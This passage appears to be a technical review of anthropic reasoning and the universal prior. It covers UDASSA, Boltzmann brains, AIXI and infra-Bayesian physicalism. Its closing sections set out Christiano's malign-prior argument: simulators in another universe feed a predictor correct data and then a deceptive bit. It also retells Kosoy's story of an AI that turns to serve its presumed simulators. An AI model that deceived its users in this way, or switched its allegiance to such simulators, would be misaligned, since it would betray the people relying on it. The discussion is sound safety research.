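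This is a strong argument against giving the Joe in room 1 more probability than the others. A supporter of UDASSA could reply that counting winners already assumes that every observer matters equally, and that a weighted count would favour bets on short addresses. That is true, but most of the actual bettors would still lose, with nothing to compensate them.

Azhar and colleagues also derive the weighting by number of observers from two simpler assumptions. Suppose a theory gives equal odds to a large universe with a million observer-instants in your state and a small universe with one. Someone outside the universe numbers all of these observer-instants.

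1. If you knew you were in the large universe, you should think you were equally likely to have any number from 1 to 1,000,000.
2. If you knew only that your number was 1, you should think the two universes equally likely, because each contains exactly one observer-instant with that number.

You are therefore a million times as likely to be in the large universe as in the small one. A locator that uses the Elias gamma code violates the first assumption because it gives low numbers more weight, and the large universe is then only about twice as likely. A locator that uses 20-bit indices violates the second because number 1 takes 20 bits in the large universe and none in the small one. The large universe then has 0.95 times the weight of the small one. If all addresses have the same length in both universes, both assumptions hold and the large universe is a million times as likely.

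This looks like SIA, but Azhar and colleagues deny that it is. They count observers when they weigh the different universes that a single theory allows, but not when they assign prior probabilities to theories, so T2 would get no advantage over T1. The distinction seems fragile, though. If physicists discovered that T1 and T2 were two outcomes of one random event at the beginning of time, each with a probability of 1/2, the same formula would make T2's universe a trillion times as likely as T1's.

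Azhar and colleagues illustrate their view with a medical example. Theory A implies that the Earth has 100 million people without a certain gene and 100 billion with it, and theory B implies that only the 100 million exist. Nobody knows who has the gene until a patient's bad reaction to a drug reveals that she doesn't. Her reaction had a probability of 1/1,001 under A and 1 under B, so it shifts the odds towards B by a factor of 1,001. Someone who accepts SIA would start out favouring A by the same factor, because A has 1,001 times as many people, and would end with even odds. A locator that uses coordinates gives the same result as SIA here, because the two theories put equally many people like her at addresses of the same length. A locator that lists the whole population gives the same result as Azhar and colleagues.

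### When every observation occurs somewhere

*Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002) explains why we can't avoid these disputes by ignoring the observer's location and testing theories only by whether they imply that somebody makes a given observation. Black holes slowly evaporate by emitting random radiation, which has a tiny probability of including a human brain in any particular state. In a large enough universe, even an event this improbable will almost certainly happen. Every possible human observation then occurs somewhere, whatever the laws of physics are.

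One theory might put the temperature of the radiation left over from the big bang at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, which is what astronomers measure, while a rival puts it at 3.1. In a big enough universe, the rival also implies that someone measures 2.7. If our evidence is only that such a measurement occurs, it has a probability of about 1 under both theories, so telescope observations could not help us choose between them. Assuming that our instruments work doesn't help, because under the rival theory random processes will also produce observers with working instruments in small regions where the temperature really is 2.7.

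Bostrom concludes that the evidence must be that *we* measure 2.7 degrees. He then applies SSA: nearly all careful observers get this result under the true theory, but only a tiny fraction do under the rival, so the measurement strongly favours the true theory. He illustrates this with three people in three rooms. If a coin lands heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard. If it lands tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. Someone who sees that their own beard is black should give heads a probability of 2/3.

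In Hutter's scheme, a locator has to print the observer's own data, so a measurement by somebody else doesn't count. Suppose one observer in 2^100 measures 2.7 degrees by a fluke under the rival theory. If all observers have indices of equal length, the flukes have a total weight of 2^(−100), and the true theory has an advantage of about 100 bits. Hutter's and Bostrom's approaches agree here because the fraction of observers who make a given observation is also their share of the locators' weight. However, Bostrom assumes that the number of observers is finite, and the fraction may not exist if there are infinitely many.

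### Infinite worlds

In a universe with infinite space, planets and random fluctuations would both produce infinitely many observers with your present experience. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* questions whether these infinities can be compared in any principled way, and whether the number of such experiences is even the right thing to compare.

Fractions of an infinite population depend on the order in which one counts. If one counts an endless row of numbered rooms in the usual order, the fraction with odd numbers settles at 1/2. If one counts them in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on, with two odd rooms before each even one, every room is still counted exactly once, but the fraction settles at 2/3. Cosmologists call the search for a correct way to take such fractions the *measure problem*. Azhar and colleagues set it aside and consider only universes with a finite volume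 of space and time. They expect their principle to work for infinite universes too, once cosmologists have adopted a measure.

Suppose God tosses a coin and creates a million Joes if it lands heads and infinitely many if it lands tails. SIA makes a Joe certain of tails, which is already a problem, and he then can't spread his belief equally over infinitely many rooms. With the Elias gamma code, the Joes in the finite world have 0.999999 times the total weight of those in the infinite one. A Joe should then give heads a probability of 49.99997 per cent and each room a definite probability.

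Because the weights always have a finite sum, this method can also compare two worlds that each contain infinitely many copies of you, which counting the copies cannot do. If only every 1,024th room in an endless row contains a copy, and the locator gives the room number in the gamma code, the copies have a total weight of 2^(−20), about a million times less than if every room contained one.

But the answers depend heavily on the code. In the gamma code, the number 1 has half the weight and the even numbers together have a quarter, so a Joe in an endless row would be three times as likely to be in an odd room as in an even one. If the numbering started at 0, and room 0 got the codeword for 1, the odds would be reversed. If the locator numbered only the occupied rooms, the sparse row would have the same total weight as the full one. So description lengths provide a measure, but the choice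 of machine and locator is as hard to justify as the choice of the order in which to count.

### Boltzmann brains

Infinite time raises a further problem. A *Boltzmann brain* is an observer that forms when particles come together by chance, with memories of a life it never lived. In the standard model of cosmology, the universe will become almost empty but stay about 2 × 10^(−30) degrees above absolute zero. If it lasts forever in this state, random fluctuations will produce infinitely many Boltzmann brains, including some with exactly your present thoughts. Most will fall apart almost immediately.

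If everyone in your subjective state has equal weight and Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain and should expect the world around you to dissolve in the next moment. Azhar and colleagues point out that a Boltzmann brain couldn't trust its memory of having survived or its reasoning about cosmology, which undermines the natural inference that the theory is false because the world hasn't dissolved.

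They therefore reject such theories as useless rather than disproved. Suppose you give even odds to two theories, one in which everyone in your state is an ordinary observer and one in which only a billionth of them are. Then you are almost certainly either an ordinary observer in a world where the first theory is true or a Boltzmann brain in a world where the second is. The chance that the second theory is true and you are still able to do science is one in two billion. The physicist Sean Carroll similarly argued that nobody could be justified in believing a theory like this, even if it were true.

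Supporters of UDASSA hope for a more direct solution, in which Boltzmann brains have so much longer locators that their numbers don't matter. (Müller claims that the problem also disappears in his theory.) For locators that use coordinates, we can test this hope with a rough calculation. The probability of a fluctuation with energy E at temperature T is proportional to e^(−E/T), in suitable units. For a 1.4-kilogram brain at the temperature above,

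E/T ≈ 4 × 10^69,

so only about one address in 2^(6 × 10^69) leads to a Boltzmann brain. The weights of all the addresses sum to at most 1, even if time never ends. Unless the code happens to favour the places where brains appear, the total weight of the Boltzmann brains is therefore about 2^(−6 × 10^69). An ordinary observer, who lives soon after the big bang, has an address of 327 bits. Even if specifying her quantum branch takes another 10^16 bits, she easily outweighs all the Boltzmann brains combined.

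A locator that searches for brains avoids the enormous coordinates, but it must still specify which brain. If fluctuations produce brain states more or less at random, very few Boltzmann brains have your data, so picking one of them from a list of all brains takes about as many bits as writing out the data. Similarly, locating our universe in Hutter's All-a-Carte string takes about as many bits as writing out the universe. An ordinary observer's data have a shorter description than a Boltzmann brain's if physics explains any substantial part of them.

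A locator for a Boltzmann brain with your data can be shorter if it searches for the brain instead of specifying its coordinates. It could first extract the ordinary observer's data up to the present moment, then search the distant future for a matching fluctuation. This adds only the instructions for stopping and searching, which might take a few hundred bits. If they take 300, the Boltzmann brains found this way have at most 2^(−300) of the ordinary observer's weight, however many there are. The ordinary observer's advantage is then far smaller than the calculation with coordinates suggested, but still large enough to make these Boltzmann brains irrelevant to any prediction.

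The hope therefore survives these tests, although nobody can rule out a shorter locator that favours Boltzmann brains. The hope also requires unequal weights for observers in the same subjective state, which Azhar and colleagues reject. Srednicki and Hartle had proposed a similar distribution, which gives weight only to copies close to a big bang. Azhar and colleagues object that, with this much freedom, a physicist could rescue almost any theory. For example, someone who wanted the radiation from the big bang to have a temperature of 5 degrees could put all the weight on a rare region where it does.

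Counting the length of the locator answers much of this objection. If only one region in 2^1,000 has a temperature of 5 degrees, picking out such a region normally takes about 1,000 bits, which count against the theory. An instruction to measure time from the big bang is much shorter, and it makes the locator favor early observers.

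## Agents that predict with the universal prior

An agent also has to know where it is, because the same action has different effects in different places. The standard idealised example is AIXI, which Hutter defined by combining Solomonoff induction with planning. AIXI receives no description of its location and learns it only as an unlabelled part of the programs that account for its inputs.

### How AIXI treats its location

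AIXI assumes that everything outside it is a single program. At each step the agent sends the program an action, and the program returns an input, which includes a reward. As in Solomonoff induction, AIXI weights these programs by length and discards any that disagree with the inputs so far. For every possible plan, AIXI then calculates

value = sum of 2^(−Length(q)) × reward(q, plan) over the surviving programs q,

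and takes the first action of the plan with the highest value. No real computer could do this.

If AIXI controls a robot with a camera, a program that predicts its inputs probably generates a world, finds the camera and converts the charges on its sensor into bits. AIXI also needs bridge rules in the other direction, from its actions to the world. The program has to find the wires that carry the agent's commands and set the currents in them. Finding a wire to the nearest millimetre in a cube ten metres across takes 40 bits, so once a program has located the camera, locating the motor wires adds little to its length.

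An address of 327 bits adds at most about 327 prediction mistakes, by the bounds in an earlier section. Learning which actions work can take far longer. For example, a robot guessing a lock's 40-bit code may need a trillion attempts.

AIXI starts with odd assumptions about its location. Before it has any data, it considers its inputs about as likely to come from a cloud of dust in outer space as from a robot's camera, because the programs that read them from each place are about equally long. It also gives too much weight to some hypotheses about trivial events. Suppose somebody is about to throw a towel over the camera for the first time. The hypothesis that physics changes forever once every pixel goes black is consistent with all of AIXI's data, and it needs only a few extra instructions because "every pixel is black" is a short description of the input. In a program for the world alone,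 the same exception would take about 327 more bits, because it would have to specify which camera.

Like any Solomonoff reasoner, AIXI does not model its own calculations as part of the world, so none of its hypotheses includes the possibility that dropping an anvil on its computer would stop those calculations. For the same reason, it does not favor a theory like evolution for explaining how the agent came to exist.

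### A prior over worlds that contain the agent

An alternative is to put the prior on whole worlds. A world program q again starts with a weight of 2^(−Length(q)), but the agent is now somewhere inside the world. The agent uses its own existence as its first piece of evidence and discards every world that is too simple to contain an agent like itself.

Supporters argue that this prior fits a large, lawful universe better than AIXI's does. The shortest programs that could supply AIXI's inputs print endless zeros or other simple patterns, so AIXI's prior gives a low probability to seeing galaxies. Suppose that the shortest program that produces a world with observers is 15,900 bits long and that the program for our world is 16,000. For an agent that has already conditioned on being in a world with observers, our world's program is only 100 bits longer than the minimum.

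They also mention two coincidences. AIXI's prior allows laws centred on the agent, yet the laws we find don't favour anyone's position. We also find brains in the world that seem to do our thinking. We would expect both if the world program makes no reference to the agent and is followed by a locator that finds it. So for AIXI, the size of the coincidence is roughly the length of the locator.

The first argument is weaker than it looks because we can condition AIXI's prior too. If we keep only programs whose output is as varied as our experience, we exclude those that print endless zeros, but not short programs that print digits with no apparent pattern.

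The alternative has a more serious gap, which Schmidhuber's formula shared. The program that runs all programs contains every computable agent, so a prior conditioned only on containing the agent gives that program more weight than our physics. Closing this gap requires a rule for dividing a world's weight among the agents in it, and if the rule uses locators, the address again adds to the description length.

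### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory developed by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, is an attempt to locate the agent without an address. It starts with a way of reasoning with sets of probability distributions. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, includes the example of a sequence whose odd-numbered bits are hard to predict. An ordinary Bayesian might treat those bits as fair coin tosses. If only a third are 1s and the prior excluded this possibility, no amount of data will correct the mistake. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead keep a set of distributions for those bits and choose the plan that does best in the worst case. This suits an agent inside the universe, because the agent can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself.

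The second ingredient is a test for which computations a universe runs. Suppose you don't know the thousandth digit of π, and a hypothesis says that a certain display will show that digit, whatever it is. On this hypothesis, the universe calculates the digit, because its physical state depends on the answer. If everything in the universe would be the same whatever the digit was, the universe doesn't calculate it. The test works only if you are uncertain of the answer. You already know that 2 + 2 is 4, so you can't ask what the world would look like otherwise, and by this test every universe runs that sum.

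The agent locates itself by applying the test to its own source code and finding the inputs on which the universe runs it. A cloud of dust is no longer a candidate because it doesn't run the agent's program, and the hypothesis doesn't have to specify which atoms belong to the camera. If the universe runs the code in several places, the agent chooses a policy for all of them, much as Dai's updateless agents do.

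The theory puts a strange restriction on the agent's preferences. They must depend on which computations the universe runs and on their results, and running more computations can never make things worse. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, then a world where it sees both must be at least as good as a world where it sees only one, which must be at least as good as a world where it sees neither. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome. Many people think that some lives are worse than no life, and Kosoy has said that every way she knows of fitting such preferences into the theory requires accepting something philosophically odd. The first presentation of the theory also included no proof of better learning guarantees than AIXI's, so the theory's advantages are so far mostly conceptual.

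### Christiano's argument

In 2016, Christiano argued that the cost of locating a sensor creates a danger for anyone who bases important decisions on the universal prior. Imagine that people build a camera for an AI, record a long sequence of bits from it and use the prior to predict the next ones. The hypothesis they have in mind, which we can call the intended one, generates our universe and reads out this camera. Christiano's rival hypothesis works differently:

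1. A short program generates a universe with simple laws and runs it for a very long time. Life appears, spreads and ends up controlling much of it.
2. The inhabitants discover their laws and realise that a short program could generate their universe. They look for the simplest ways such a program could read out bits, such as sampling one particular cell at regular intervals.
3. They search other possible universes for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions. They pick one of these predictors and write into the cell whatever its sensor would record.
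4. After being right for a long time, they write something false at a moment when the false prediction will make the predictor do what they want.

Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) illustrates the idea with an invented programming language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add an instruction to run it. Any safeguards in the outer language then don't apply. Similarly, the shortest program for a camera's data might rely on the inhabitants of another universe to produce the data.

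Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then mislead without needing extra length for an instruction to switch. The program contains only some laws, a starting state and a rule for reading out bits, and the inhabitants think of the rest, including the switch.

The limits on total error don't remove the danger either. A false prediction eliminates the rival hypothesis once the true bit arrives, but the predictor may already have acted. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, which accepts that the prior is malign, considers people who want to predict what somebody will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. If they act on the forecast immediately, they do so a year before the true answer can correct it.

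### Comparing the two sums

The rival hypothesis doesn't need our laws or the camera's address in its program, but it has costs of its own.

| | Intended hypothesis | Rival hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| World | Our laws: W bits | Any simple laws that lead to life: V bits |
| Reading rule | This camera's address and bridge rule: A bits | Any short rule whose output the inhabitants can control: C bits |
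| Motive | None needed | The chance that they try: D bits |
| Target | Already specified | The chance that they pick this camera: T bits |

A chance of p costs log2(1/p) bits, so if one civilisation in a thousand tries, D is 10. The last row is the hardest to estimate. Suppose the inhabitants choose their targets in proportion to the targets' weight under the universal prior, but consider only data that feed important predictions. Let I be the total weight of all such data. The weight of our camera's data is about 2^(−W−A) on the intended hypothesis, so its share of the inhabitants' attention is 2^(−W−A)/I, and

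T = W + A − log2(1/I).

When we put this into the comparison, W + A appears on both sides and cancels. The rival hypothesis is shorter if and only if

log2(1/I) > V + C + D.

The left-hand side is the number of bits the inhabitants save by ignoring data that nobody uses for anything important. Most of the bits in the camera's address rule out empty space, which the inhabitants never consider, so the address matters only indirectly. If 2^70 of the 2^327 addresses in the visible universe point to a sensor used for an important prediction, ignoring the others saves 257 bits. The inhabitants save more bits by also ignoring universes in which nobody makes such predictions.

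Christiano guesses that the rival hypothesis might start with a weight of more than one in a million or one in a billion, which would put V + C + D at 20 to 30 bits. Xu gives a more detailed estimate for a universe based on the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. The rules take 6 bytes in the most convenient language, a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square takes 8 bytes, and a reading rule takes 2, totaling 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu's range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

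Everything in this estimate except the rules is a guess. People have found ten-cell patterns that grow forever, but nobody has found a small pattern that leads to intelligent life. The 6-byte program is also the shortest of four in different languages, and the longest takes 96 bytes. Xu picks the shortest because the inhabitants can concentrate on predictors whose reference machine makes their universe simple. The rival is therefore strong only against a predictor that uses such a machine.

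Xu suggests that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other universes and decisions saves 30 to 40 bits, which is not enough to offset even the 128 bits. The argument therefore depends on the much larger saving from ignoring places where nobody uses the prior.

Xu also reasons that a predictor who knows it is making an important decision has at least a megabyte of data, so any surviving program has at least a million bytes, which leaves plenty of room for a civilisation. This step seems wrong, because a program can be much shorter than the data it produces. A program that consists of physics plus an address is much shorter than a megabyte, unless the data contain very many chance events.

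### What the inhabitants could know

A critic replied to Christiano in 2021 that the inhabitants would have no idea which of their actions affected the program's output. A universal machine writes to its output tape but never reads from it, so the tape's contents don't affect the universe on the work tapes. The inhabitants could study their world forever without finding any evidence of what the program prints. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one prints a 0.

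The critic's example is a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape. It can be in 80 situations, and in each it may print a 0, a 1 or nothing. That gives 3^80 possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which no amount of intelligence can reduce. If the inhabitants build a huge beacon, they are only guessing that the output rule also singles out what looks special to them.

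Christiano answered that the inhabitants don't need to know how their universe is read out. Many programs generate the same universe and differ only in the readout, so the inhabitants are in all of them at once. They can write the same message in several places without affecting the programs that read from elsewhere. They also don't need to know which signal a program reads as 1. Suppose they send the camera's record followed by a false bit, using one frequency of light for 1 and another for 0. A program that decodes the frequencies the wrong way round outputs the whole record inverted. Its first bit is wrong, so the agent rules it out before predicting the last bit.

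This answer seems right about what the inhabitants could do. They only need to make the false continuation more common among the programs that reproduce the record, and most output rules are excluded because they produce nonsense. Christiano adds that the intended hypothesis has the same difficulty, but worse, because whoever built the camera wasn't trying to make its data easy to read out. The data might be magnetic marks on part of a hard drive on a moving planet. A civilisation that knows its own physics could choose something much simpler, such as the most energetic events in the universe.

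The critic's doubts about motive are harder to dismiss. If the inhabitants think that somebody is running their universe to make predictions, they may also think that a wrong bit will end it, which would make sending a false prediction suicidal. And if they have only a tiny chance of affecting anything, sensible inhabitants would use their resources for something else. Christiano replies that they could decide at random, making a serious attempt with a probability of 1 per cent, which adds only 7 bits to the hypothesis's description length. The critic thinks that so many steps of the story need this kind of help that it ends up depending entirely on random choices rather than on the inhabitants' intelligence.

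### The bit estimates

The critic also proposed a competitor to the rival hypothesis. If restricting attention to important data saves so many bits, a program could apply the restriction directly, without any inhabitants and so without anyone who has a motive to deceive. It would go through possible worlds, find data that people use for important predictions and print one of these sequences in proportion to its weight. Its locator would resemble those that search by description, but it would search for importance rather than for stars and people.

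The critic then estimated how many bits each hypothesis needs, excluding those that specify a particular camera, since both hypotheses need the same number of bits for that.

| Part of the hypothesis | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent inhabitants appear | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The program hasn't printed anything before they are ready | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18 to 150 |
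| They decide to print data that matter to predictors | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to mislead at the end | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Total with inhabitants | 96 | 47 to 277 |
| Direct program | 30 | 18 to 100 |

On the best guesses, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, so it has about 10^20 times the weight. The critic gave each range a 50% chance of containing the estimate that another hour of thought would produce. During the discussion, the guess for the number of bits needed to control the output fell from 40 to 25, which reduces the gap to 51 bits.

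Christiano pointed out that the two decisions together take 20 bits, so the critic was assuming that only one civilisation in a million would try. He found this surprisingly low but not indefensible. His main objection was to the 30 bits for the direct program. He thought that for any program that searches for data used in important predictions, there is an obviously simpler one that searches for a signal a civilisation has deliberately made easy to find. The critic's first impression was that the two searches would differ by only 8 to 15 bits.

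The two ranges overlap, and changing the reference machine could shift either total by more than the gap between them, so the estimates can't determine which hypothesis has more weight. They do show that the disagreement is now mostly about two rivals of the intended hypothesis. If the estimated saving is right for either rival, the shortest program for an important camera's data doesn't simply give the camera's coordinates.

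### When to start reading

The second row of the table reflects another objection, that specifying how long the program must wait before it prints might take many bits. Life takes a long time to appear, so a program that printed from the first moment would print billions of bits before anybody could control the output.

Defenders reply that a large number can have a short description, like the tower of powers of two in the first section. The inhabitants can choose any such number and be ready at that time, whereas the intended hypothesis has to specify the second at which the camera started recording, which takes 59 bits. Defenders add that the program could wait for a signal, such as a pattern in one cell that would almost never arise by chance, and start reading after it. The inhabitants could then take as long as they wanted.

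These replies work for the start of the reading, but not for every reading rule. Xu notes that some simple rules sample a cell at every step, perhaps faster than any machine in that universe could change it. The inhabitants would then have to use a slower rule, which takes more bits to specify.

### Simulating someone who uses the prior

A later objection concerns the third step of Christiano's argument, in which the inhabitants look for people who use the universal prior. The inhabitants can influence this prior, but nobody can compute it, so in a computable universe they can't simulate its users to work out what they will do. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such an approximation would favour fast programs. A program that runs a whole universe to print a few bits is extremely slow, so the inhabitants can't influence the people who use the approximation.

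Timing is also a problem. A predictor who considers all programs considers the inhabitants' own universe too, so an exact simulation of that predictor would contain a simulation of the inhabitants, running much more slowly than they do. By the time the inner simulation reached the moment when the program reads their cell, that moment would be far in the inhabitants' past.

One reply is that the inhabitants don't need exact simulations. An expert who advises a government along with nine others can guess how officials will weigh the advice without simulating the government. That is true, but the other nine can guess too, so the expert gains influence only by guessing better than they do.

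Theorists can also avoid the contradiction by giving every program access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that predicts what programs with the same device will do and may answer at random when no definite answer is consistent. If the inhabitants try to do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, the only consistent answer is random, and the message they send may be only noise. Defenders think this case is exceptional. If the inhabitants have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent with the oracle's answers, the oracle has supplied 99 bits of information about what they will do. Neither side has offered a formal model of the whole situation, so it is hard to say which case is typical.

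Others question whether the prior's predictions are mistaken. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes the writer's earlier, sceptical view that if the universal prior gives serious weight to the possibility that somebody is simulating us and will interfere, then so should we, and there is no attack. The writer has since partly abandoned this view. A comment on the post suggests that the problem may have more to do with decisions than with beliefs, since an agent could accept that it might be in a simulation and still refuse to do what the simulators want.

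If enough agents refused, there would be little point in trying to manipulate them. Xu considers the extreme case in which everyone distrusts the prior and nobody uses it, so nobody bothers to influence it. This would no longer hold if some universes contained predictors who had never thought of the problem.

### Agents with limited computation

Any real agent has to use a computable method, so it has no guarantee that its predictions will converge on the truth for every computable process. Its method may also exclude the rival hypothesis, which requires an enormous amount of computation that the universal prior does not penalize.

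The *speed prior* penalises a program by the logarithm of its running time as well as by its length. A program that updates every Planck-sized cell of the visible universe at every Planck time performs about 2^820 updates, one for each address at that resolution, so its penalty is about 820 bits. The intended hypothesis also incurs this penalty if it generates our whole universe to read one camera. The rival's penalty is larger if its inhabitants simulate us in full detail, and possibly smaller if they find shortcuts. A program that simulates only the camera's surroundings is longer but avoids most of the penalty, and it could end up with more weight than either.

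A simpler restriction is to consider only programs below a fixed length and running time. Hutter's AIXI-tl limits AIXI in this way. As another comment on the post points out, the number of mistakes such a method makes is still bounded relative to any predictor short and fast enough to be included. Tight limits would exclude every program that runs a universe, whether it belongs to the intended hypothesis or to the rival.

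Kosoy, who reviewed *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* in its comments, doesn't think that settles the matter. She argues that any agent could have the problem if it prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own inputs and is intelligent enough to reason about which universes contain civilisations. The problem, in her view, doesn't come from the universal prior's neglect of running time, and an agent could consider the rival hypothesis in outline without running it. In her story, wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. It learns the laws of that world easily but can't explain why it is itself and not one of the wizards or a milkmaid. It concludes that somebody is simulating the world from its point of view, since this would account for its location in fewer bits, and it starts to serve the simulators.

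A reader objected that the designers could make an agent stop and ask for help whenever its hypotheses recommended different actions. Kosoy replied that an agent that stopped for every small disagreement would never do anything, and that one that ignored hypotheses below some threshold might ignore the true one, which could be hundreds of bits longer than its rival. The reader also found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident of any argument of this kind. Kosoy answered that this was only because we don't yet know enough about other possible universes, and asked the reader to imagine that the simulation hypothesis explained the exact values of certain physical constants when nothing else could.

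Kosoy's own remedy removes the advantage the rival gets from a shorter bridge rule. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a universe that simulates the agent still counts as running the agent's code, but the simulators gain nothing by making that copy easy to read out. Xu describes a more modest defence, in which some unpredictable detail of history determines the reference machine. The inhabitants of another universe would then have to simulate that history precisely to find out which predictors favoured them, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits they save by choosing among machines. They would still keep the larger saving from ignoring places where nobody predicts anything.
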